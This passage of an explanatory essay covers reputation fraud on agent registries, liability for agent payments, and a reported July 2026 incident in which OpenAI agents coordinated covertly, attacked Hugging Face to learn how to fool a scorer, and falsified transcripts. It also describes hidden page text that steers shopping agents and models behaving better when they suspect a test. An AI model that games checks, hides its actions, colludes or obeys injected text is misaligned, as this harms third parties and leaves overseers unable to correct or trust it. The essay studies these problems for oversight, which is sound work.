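An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. On Base, these would cost about a cent in total. The typical agent in the study needed only one such rating. The security firm CertiK notes in its review of the code, *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, that one account can rate the same agent repeatedly and each rating counts equally. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

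Almost no ratings came with evidence of a real transaction. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment records on the Base blockchain. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent a digital-dollar payment of the type used by x402, a payment system for agents.

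Faking a score was also very cheap. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of a false rating, and one such rating would typically push its score past 90. Those payments are only a rough guide to what a fraudster could steal. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure actual losses, and some buyers may ignore the scores. But if Maya's agent relied on them, Tom could spend a fraction of a cent to help persuade it to send him $65.

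### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues looked for false identities by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. A new account needs money for fees, and one person who creates many accounts will often fund them from the same place.

A company could fund accounts for many unrelated customers, so this doesn't prove fraud. But some of the largest groups of reviewers also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, which looks more like an automated program than a series of customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers had submitted all 29,444 ratings.

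The flagged reviewers didn't always raise an agent's score. Where an agent also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered its score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some groups may have been attacking rivals or filling the registry with meaningless entries. An automated rating service that used several accounts might look similar. In any of these cases, a buyer would be wrong to count the ratings as separate opinions.

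### Which repairs would work

Supporters of ERC-8004 can reply that it was never presented as providing a finished score. The standard states that unfiltered ratings are vulnerable to false identities, requires anyone requesting a summary to choose which reviewers to include, and leaves more complex scoring to other services. At least one service, Helixa, already calculates its own score instead of using the plain average. Xiong and colleagues answer that these services still have to work with the same poor ratings, and that the promised system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet.

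They propose several changes, some of which are simple. The registry could define a unit and range for each tag, hide agents that don't respond, and limit how much any one reviewer's ratings count. It could also use the median (the middle rating), so one extreme rating would have little effect. But false identities can still outvote honest reviewers. If nine customers give an agent 40, ten false reviewers who give it 100 raise the median to 100, and their ratings cost less than three cents on Base.

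Requiring proof of payment would not by itself prevent false reviews. Tom could open ten accounts and use each to pay his own agent $65. All ten payments would be real, and he would get back everything except the fees. Faking reviews this way would become expensive only if someone else took a share of each payment. If a marketplace charged 5 per cent, each false review would cost him $3.25.

A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* suggests requiring a deposit for every agent, so that creating 10,000 false agents would require 10,000 deposits. Someone would still have to decide when to confiscate a deposit. A deposit large enough to deter a rich cheat could also exclude an honest newcomer, as Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees.

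Xiong and colleagues' most important proposal is to limit the influence of each principal, however many accounts it uses. They suggest identifying principals by a common source of funds or by a credential. An attacker who knows about the funding check can send money to each account by a different route, so the check would mainly catch careless attackers. A credential is harder to evade, but it requires an issuer. Anyone could still register an agent, but only people the issuer accepted could have much effect on an agent's reputation.

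### What the validation registry could add

When Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data, nobody had deployed the validation registry on the main versions of the three blockchains, so their results don't cover the part of ERC-8004 intended for high-value work. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one project described a live test that gave others at least 24 hours to dispute a result. That delay may be acceptable for an expensive calculation but not for a purchase that has to go through in seconds.

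Independent checks could be much better evidence than ratings when a computer can repeat the work, because they could show that an agent had run the right program or reached the right answer. They are less useful for Maya, because repeating the negotiation wouldn't show whether Tom had sent the bicycle. She would also need to know that Tom didn't control the validator. The draft allows a validator to be a single trusted agent or a committee, and leaves penalties for dishonest validators to other systems.

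### Limiting what a false reputation can cost

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agents on blockchain-based markets by October 2026. The system it describes assumes that many of these agents could be fake and limits how much money honest agents can lose to them. It uses the same principle as max-flow, which treats each statement of trust as a pipe of limited width.

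Suppose Maya's agent trusts Ana's and Ben's agents with up to $100 each. Ana's agent trusts Tom's with $40 and Ben's trusts it with $10. Maya can pay Tom at most $50 through these links, so AgentValve would refuse the $65 payment for the bicycle. If she bought a $45 wheel instead, the system would work as follows:

1. Software outside the blockchain finds a route from Maya to Tom, sending $40 through Ana and $5 through Ben.
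2. A smart contract checks that each link has enough room, makes the payment and reserves the $45. Only $5 of trust in Tom remains available.
3. If Maya reports that the wheel arrived, the contract releases the $45 for future payments.
4. If she reports that it didn't, those links permanently lose that much capacity.

Tom could create 10,000 false customers who each trusted him with a million dollars, but this would not raise the limits on the links from Ana and Ben. Honest agents can never have more at risk in total than they have chosen to extend to dishonest ones. This limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities.

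A dishonest buyer could also file false complaints to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes this costly because the buyer must first gain access by paying honest sellers. If routes are limited to five links, each dollar the buyer pays them can destroy at most $4 of trust.

AgentValve limits Maya's loss but doesn't return her money. Tom can also earn more trust by serving people well, then steal a larger sum. Processing a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, which is reasonable when buying a bicycle but high for agents that buy services for a few cents. The system also needs some honest members, called TrustRoots, from which trust can start. A new seller can get a first link by paying one of them. Whoever chooses the TrustRoots has much the same power as whoever chose EigenTrust's pre-trusted members.

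### What open entry is to blame for

Many of the worst failures had little to do with open entry. Moltbook could have protected its database, counted votes correctly and enforced its posting limits while still letting anyone join. A new version of ERC-8004 could change its mixed scales, plain averages and unlimited repeat ratings. These repairs are worth making just to prevent accidents and the crudest attacks.

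The remaining problem is that nobody can tell how many people are behind a group of accounts, because anyone can join. Both networks made this worse by displaying counts of agents, votes or ratings as though each came from a different person. Making ratings more expensive might help. Ratings cost at least 13 times as much on Ethereum as on the other two blockchains, and flagged reviewers wrote 41 per cent of the ratings on Ethereum, compared with over 90 per cent on the others. But the three blockchains also differ in who uses them and what for, which may explain the gap, and a fee of a few cents wouldn't deter someone who hoped to steal $65.

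Openness did make the problem much easier to discover. Xiong and colleagues could examine every rating, whereas Li had to infer from timing what Moltbook's owners were doing. But detection doesn't lead to punishment, because ERC-8004 was deliberately designed without a body like the browser makers, which could exclude a careless web certificate authority for all their users. The identity contract that CertiK reviewed is labelled "upgradeable", so someone may be able to change the rules, and users would have to trust that person too.

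An open registry can therefore work as a directory, and perhaps as a place to store evidence that others can check. Its ratings become useful once buyers start from reviewers they have an independent reason to trust, or once someone verifies the people behind the accounts. Even then, neither the ratings nor AgentValve would get Maya's money back if the bicycle never arrived.

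## Payments by AI agents: liability and disputes

Maya would probably get her money back if she had paid by credit card. People use cards at online shops they have never heard of because a bank will usually refund them if the goods don't arrive. This is mostly assurance, since Maya can buy safely without knowing whether Tom is honest.

### How cards protect buyers from strangers

A card payment involves two banks. One issued Maya's card, and the other, called the acquirer, lets Tom's shop accept cards. A network such as Visa connects the banks and sets rules for both.

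In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps what a cardholder can lose to a thief at $50, or at zero if the thief used only the card's details online. If a seller won't settle a dispute over a purchase, the cardholder can also take it to her own bank. This right generally covers purchases over $50 made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and state law determines where an online purchase took place. If goods never arrive, she can use a separate procedure for billing errors.

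Tom's bank has a financial reason to be careful about which merchants it accepts, because it has to cover the refunds if Tom takes the money and disappears. Visa also penalises acquirers such as Tom's bank if their merchants attract too many disputes. Digital Transactions (2026) gives the limits as 1.5 per cent for a merchant, and 0.5 and 0.7 per cent for an acquirer. According to SeamlessChex, a payments company, the acquirer pays $4 for each transaction counted against it at the lower limit and $8 at the higher one. A certificate authority has less reason to care whom it certifies, because it loses nothing when a correctly certified site robs a visitor.

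Suppose Maya buys the bicycle from Tom's shop herself, paying $65 by Visa, and it never arrives. The table shows how her complaint proceeds, using deadlines from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants.

| Stage | What happens | Who is out $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Maya's bank pays Tom's bank, which pays Tom | Maya, once she pays her bill |
| Complaint | Maya contacts Tom and then her bank, usually within 120 days of the purchase or expected delivery | Maya, or her bank if she withholds payment |
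| Chargeback | Maya's bank takes the money back from Tom's bank, which takes it from Tom | Tom, or his bank if he has disappeared |
| Response | Tom's bank has 30 days to send evidence, such as proof of delivery | Maya if the evidence is good, otherwise Tom |
| Pre-arbitration | One bank has 30 days to challenge the result, and the other has 30 days to answer | Whichever side gives in |
| Arbitration | A bank has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling, which costs $600 | The losing side |

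A ruling costs more than nine times as much as the bicycle, so both sides have good reason to settle earlier. The process is simpler if a cardholder says she never made a purchase. ChargebackStop explains that Visa's rules assign the loss automatically in disputes over fraud or authorisation, so the banks don't have to establish exactly what happened. Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019. Some came from buyers who had received what they ordered and claimed otherwise, which merchants call friendly fraud.

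### What changes when an agent buys

The $50 limit applies only when someone uses the card without authority. In an example from the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or colleague is liable for whatever that person buys, even if it goes beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the card. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that some banks plan to tell customers they will treat AI agents the same way. Under that approach, Maya could owe nothing if a thief used her card number to spend $650 online, but the full $650 if her own agent spent it by mistake.

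Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reaches a similar conclusion about payments from US bank accounts, which count as authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials. If she pays by credit card, she can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss in those cases, even if it did nothing wrong. The law doesn't settle whether Maya could recover her money from the company that provides her agent.

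British law is unsettled too. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that payment rules require customers to know the amount and the payee, which is hard to meet if an agent chooses both. The Treasury's consultation on agent payments closed in October 2026, and Chargeflow reports that the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

Agents still make few card purchases. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted an American Express executive who thought there had probably been as many press releases about such purchases as transactions. In November, Mint still described the number of purchases as small, although Meta's Muse and other assistants had recently begun shopping with users' cards. Payment executives said, without giving figures, that agents' purchases led to more returns and more fraud, including orders from fake shops that never deliver.

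Companies disagree about whether to allow purchases by AI agents. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that use its customers' card numbers, while executives at other large banks told reporters that agents are very difficult to detect. Amazon has blocked Muse from buying, but Walmart plans to let customers authorise agents.

### What the signed records contain

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for recording what a customer allowed an agent to buy. It uses signed credentials called mandates. The newer version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Suppose Maya asks her agent to buy a folding bicycle for up to $70 while she is at work:

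1. The agent turns her request into conditions, such as the type of goods, the highest price and an expiry date.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary software, and not on a language model, shows Maya the conditions. She signs them, and they name her agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a bicycle, and Tom's shop signs an offer that states the item and price.
4. The agent signs mandates for this exact offer, which a hash ties to the offer.
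5. Tom's shop checks the purchase against Maya's conditions. The company that holds her card details checks the payment before releasing them.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If Maya is available, she can sign the final purchase herself. Under the first version of AP2, a shop could require her to do so if it found her conditions too vague.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant tell whether it is dealing with an approved agent. Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own signing key, according to VentureBeat. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to check the agent's signature on each request. This check also shows that nobody has altered the request. Visa can also store a customer's instructions and compare a purchase with them. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* gives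 the example of a $500 limit on a hotel or an airline ticket.

Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that works only within limits the customer sets. Mastercard ties each purchase to a particular agent, so the customer can see which one acted. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which records the customer's instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Verifiable Intent shows each party only the details it needs.

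### An agent that spends too much

Suppose Maya's agent agrees to pay $90 despite her $70 limit. Under the newer version of AP2, the purchase should fail because ordinary code has to check it against her conditions. If it goes through anyway, the mandates prove that the agent exceeded its limit and that at least one company failed to stop it, but they don't establish whether the agent's provider, the shop or the company holding the card details should pay.

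The first version of AP2 includes this kind of mistake among its examples but leaves liability to each payment network. TinyFish, a technology company, found no category for agents' mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules.

An agent could also overspend by using the same signed conditions to buy bicycles from two shops. AP2 forbids an agent from trying again unless the first attempt was rejected, but neither shop can see the other's sale, and each would have a valid record of a purchase for under $70. The company that holds Maya's card details would be best placed to notice the second payment.

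### A request the agent misreads

Now suppose Maya tells her agent that the bicycle has to fit under her desk. The agent writes the conditions as "folding bicycle, up to $70", she signs them, and it buys one that is too big. The record proves that she approved those words and that the purchase matched them, so the shop can show that it met the mandate. The record doesn't include the conversation about the desk, because AP2 doesn't cover how an agent interprets a request. Maya and her agent's provider are left to argue over whether she should have noticed that the desk requirement was missing.

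Asking the customer to approve the final purchase would help only if she checked it carefully, which would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save. If she signed for the wrong item, her signature would be the key evidence under AP2's guide. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, argues that regulation should define how loosely an agent may interpret what a customer wants. But agents' decisions are hard to inspect, so even the provider may not be able to explain what went wrong.

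Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes how everyone involved in a disputed purchase may have a plausible defence. The merchant relied on an apparently valid order, the payment company used a valid channel, and the platform can show that the agent stayed within its settings. The customer can still say she never agreed to this purchase.

American Express avoids some of these arguments by agreeing to cover certain mistakes. *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that the company will protect both the cardholder and the merchant if an authorised agent makes an error. According to American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, this applies only to its US credit cards and to registered agents that send it the customer's approved instructions. American Express therefore has a reason to be careful about which agents it registers, much as an acquirer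 has to be careful about merchants. But it might not consider Maya's oversized bicycle an error, because the purchase matched the conditions she signed.

### A page written to fool the agent

A seller could also manipulate the agent directly. Suppose Tom's page contains text hidden from people that instructs shopping agents to choose his bicycle. Maya's agent obeys and passes over a better bicycle at the same price. Tom's shop signs an accurate offer and delivers what the offer describes.

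The record proves what Tom offered and what Maya allowed, but not why her agent chose him. To find out, an investigator would need a copy of the page as the agent read it. It would still be unclear whether only Tom was at fault, or also the provider whose agent was so easy to fool.

Simpler deceptions are easier to deal with. If Tom's signed offer describes a folding bicycle and he sends a toy one, his signature is evidence against him. If a fake shop sends nothing, Maya can dispute the payment in the usual way, and the shop's bank bears the loss if the shop has vanished. Mușat says American Express would treat an attacker's takeover of her agent as fraud, not as an error by the agent.

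### Terms an agent can read

A payment record doesn't necessarily show which terms applied to a sale or who should settle a dispute. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that provides arbitration, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched a standard to fill this gap. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes the standard as free to use and open to any company.

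A seller using the protocol publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch draft, requires only that the file link to a downloadable copy of the seller's terms. The file can also include a hash of that copy and name a method for resolving disputes. The buyer's agent reads the terms and checks the hash before paying. The hash is then stored with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so neither side can later substitute a different version.

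When both sides accept the draft's dispute fields, they choose where to settle disputes and under which law. Legal Context Protocol notes that US courts generally enforce such choices if they are fair and the seller communicated them reasonably. US law already recognises contracts made between electronic agents without human review, but courts may still have to decide what counts as reasonable communication when only a program has read the terms.

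The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that proving what the terms were doesn't make them enforceable, and that the Legal Context Protocol doesn't resolve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. The protocol would therefore leave the main questions in Maya's three disputes open. Formal proceedings can also cost more than a small purchase is worth. For these cases, the protocol's *Level 4* suggests escrow or independent software that compares what a seller promised with what it delivered.

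The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could gain business if agents choose arbitration, although the protocol lets sellers name other methods. In introducing the protocol, the AAA cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will be involved in 90 per cent of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. Nobody has yet measured agent trade near this scale.

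### Can cryptography replace liability?

Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that legal penalties don't work on AI agents. People keep agreements partly because they fear shame, fines or prison, but nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in a way that matters. Xu concludes that trust in agents has to rest on cryptographic identities, which show who acted, and on smart contracts, which enforce agreements automatically. For example, an agent that needs a calculation could put the payment in a smart contract, which would release the money once another agent proved it had done the work.

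This suits tiny jobs that a computer can easily check. Xu points out that card processors typically charge at least $0.30, so nobody would use a card to pay a tenth of a cent for a piece of data. Losing such a small payment hardly matters, and a chargeback would cost far more than it recovered.

A smart contract for the sale of a bicycle would still need someone to report the delivery honestly. Xu also wants agents to create their own identities, which would make whitewashing as easy as it was on eBay. Agents would put up their reputations as collateral to discourage cheating. But an agent that acts to protect its reputation could probably learn to avoid fines too, and an agent that responds to neither would not be deterred by the risk of losing its collateral.

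Even if penalties have no effect on agents, they can fall on the people or organisations behind them, as Törnberg proposed. Similarly, employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work.

### Making companies and owners responsible

Schneier argues that the law should bind the people and companies that build and control AI systems. It would set minimum security standards and transparency rules, and limit how far AI services may spy on or manipulate their users. Penalties would have to be large enough to make trustworthy behaviour worthwhile. He doesn't expect the market to achieve this alone, because companies underinvest in security that mainly protects other people.

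An agent's developer has more reason to prevent mistakes if it has to pay for them. Suppose an agent makes a $65 mistake in one of every 1,000 purchases, and its users make a million purchases a year. The mistakes cost $65,000 a year, but only 6.5 cents per purchase, so few users would switch agents because of them. If the developer had to pay, it would have a reason to spend $20,000 on preventing them. Users also need to bear some of the losses, because otherwise they have little reason to set sensible limits. Signed mandates could help divide the cost by showing whether the agent stayed within the limits the user chose.

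Payment networks are already acting as private regulators. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. Mondaq explains that Visa requires agent platforms to register, verify users' instructions, enforce their limits and keep records. Customers can still sue a platform that follows these rules. But TinyFish reports that cardholders must acknowledge their own responsibility, which may make it harder for them to recover money.

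### Where liability falls short

Liability deters only people whom a victim or regulator can find. An operator may be anonymous or live in a country whose courts won't help, and a company may dissolve before anyone sues it. Xu's proposal would make this problem worse by giving agents money and identities that are independent of any human. Schneier maintains that there is always a responsible human, but acknowledges that this may change.

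Some owners are easy to find but have too little money to pay. Suppose a company with $1,000 runs an agent that steals $65 from each of 100 buyers. If the owners move the stolen $6,500 out of reach, a court can collect only the $1,000, however large a fine it orders. To address this, card networks make the acquirer pay when a merchant can't. Agent platforms could face a similar duty or have to carry insurance, but this could exclude some honest newcomers, as entry fees do.

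Harm can also have several causes. Maya's vague request, a misleading page and a weakness in her agent might together produce a bad purchase that none of them would have caused alone. A rule can assign such a loss without first establishing fault, as card network rules do. This works best when the loss is the price of a purchase, because the bank knows how much to return and which payment to reverse.

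A dispute process works less well when many agents cause harm together. Suppose thousands of shopping agents detect that folding bicycles are selling out, and each orders early so that its owner doesn't miss out. Their orders worsen the shortage, and the price doubles. The people who paid double have no grounds for a dispute, because every agent followed its instructions and every bicycle arrived as described.

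## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: outside investigation and audit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly disobeyed their instructions and did harm together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

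Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible to solve in the required way. OpenAI reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers alone.

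The agents therefore expected someone to check their work, which led them to hide their cheating rather than stop. In the merchants' formula, a higher chance of discovery makes honesty more profitable. The formula leaves out that a higher chance of discovery also makes hiding the evidence more valuable.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and said so publicly the next day. It had missed earlier warnings. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in May, and after a security alert on 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test then running didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these warnings could have led it to act sooner.

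### Orders from strangers

Any agent could post on the shared message board under any name. One accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures. A signature could show that two messages came from the same source, but nobody had verified who that source was. One agent considered checking a signature, then apparently acted on the message without doing so.

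Authority on the board was just as informal. One agent gave a set of notes to a newcomer with the same task, because the newcomer had more budget left, and the newcomer then became a coordinator. While active, this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it.

The agents also made rules to avoid interfering with one another, such as letting any agent veto a plan. One agent dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to data after another objected that this would be manipulative. A different agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

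These rules could establish which agent did what. But only OpenAI could have approved work outside the test, and even OpenAI couldn't have authorised a break-in at another company. An agent that receives a request needs to know who sent it and whether the sender has the right to make it. Signatures help identify the sender. To check the sender's right to make the request, the agent needs something like the signed mandates in Google's payment protocol, which state what a principal has allowed.

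### Cooperation against the principal's wishes

OpenAI's agents did extremely well by the standard of the experiments with bots, where more cooperation was a sign of success. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, rarely tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, and sometimes volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others.

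The agents were reliable partners to one another but not to OpenAI. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes this habit spread to unofficial channels. A marketplace could have the same problem on a smaller scale if Maya's and Tom's agents helped each other hide a mistake from both of them.

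At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. The agents apparently thought that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could fix the second problem by giving agents a channel for reports.

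A conspiracy among people becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each of 700 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one would report it would be 99.9 per cent. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal model, so their decisions weren't independent. If one copy saw no reason to tell anyone, most of the others probably wouldn't either.

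### What the investigators could establish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At the end of July, the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed.

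METR had recently described what a full investigation would require, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators received.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents, but not to the internal model behind the rest |
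| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | No such searches, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |

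The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days and began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. It provided more when the investigators asked, but didn't provide the complete record of the message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. During the second visit, they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30 per cent.

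For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in their collection. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests. The record could therefore mislead a reader, much as the source code of Thompson's compiler misled his colleagues. The falsification would probably have gone unreported if the investigation had ended after two days.

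The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, some of which were millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra doesn't believe the model deceived the investigators but can't confirm this. Another company's model could have provided a useful check on their work.

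OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, and the two accounts differ on some important points. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to examine 100 of the agents that joined at the busiest time. They classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues hadn't checked these classifications carefully.

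OpenAI also states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but the investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs. The investigators couldn't resolve this, because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Who set the terms

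The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier message boards and later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators could therefore explain in detail why an agent joined the attack, but not why OpenAI's staff had let a test continue in June. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

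OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that they could not indicate. They stated that it had not. This protection is useful because it lets a company keep trade secrets but prevents it from hiding that it has suppressed a major finding.

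METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. Its need for future access may matter more, because an investigator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle, as eBay's buyers did when they feared retaliation. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

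### The case for compulsory investigation

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed what happened if the companies had stayed silent. That claim may be slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own and contacted the FBI, which might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. But Hugging Face could see only its own systems, and the warnings from May and June were inside OpenAI.

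OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, as the title of Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) suggests. In a later article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they write that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want the United States to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. That board can demand evidence and question employees, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

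The new body would investigate only incidents that met a clear threshold, and the law would protect certain confidential information. It could still employ specialists from groups such as METR. After an incident like the one in July, it could decide for itself which months to examine, require access to the internal model and interview the staff who handled the June alert. Its investigators would also not need to please the company to be invited back.

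Unlike a plane crash, agents' misbehaviour inside a company's systems can easily go unnoticed by outsiders, so compulsory investigation would do little without compulsory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes both. Companies would have to report some incidents, anyone could report others voluntarily, and an independent agency would investigate the significant ones. The threshold would have to be fairly high, since METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions by May 2026.

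Compulsion could also make people less open. The investigators depended on OpenAI's researchers answering freely, and staff might say much less to an official whose findings could be used in a lawsuit. To avoid this problem in air accident investigations, US law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage frank answers, but a victim such as Hugging Face would then have to prove its case separately.

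### Auditors under the White House Accord

Unlike an investigation, an audit can look for weaknesses before something goes wrong. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because more capable agents will find new holes. Even designs meant to make unsafe states unreachable would need someone to check that they work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX told the US government that they would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess those controls.

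These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

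The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding auditor or a lenient one.

### When a model suspects a test

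Even a demanding auditor may learn less from tests than it hopes, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can pass many tests and still misbehave in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected none of 1,000 tests, an auditor would almost certainly see some misbehaviour. If it suspected 960 of them, only 40 would be informative, and the auditor would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

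This is the worst case, because a model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test and broke the rules to pass it. An auditor can also examine records of ordinary use, if the company keeps complete records and lets the auditor choose which to read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewing these records, auditing models before release and investigating incidents could all become harder.

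### Why guardians need guardians

The sociologist Susan Shapiro described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), which asks how societies control people whom others must rely on without knowing them personally. Societies use rules, limits on who may enter a profession, inspectors and arrangements that resemble insurance. But inspectors and insurers are also strangers whom others must rely on, so each new guardian creates another opportunity for abuse. Shapiro argues that when a guardian fails, people sometimes respond by placing even more trust in guardians.

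DigiNotar and the medieval judge were guardians of this kind. The Accord adds several guardians, who will help most if they have separate sources of information and different interests. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee all rely on the same incomplete logs, three approvals provide little more assurance than one. An auditor who wants the company to renew the audit contract shares some of the company's interest in a favourable result.

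### Who should choose and pay the auditor

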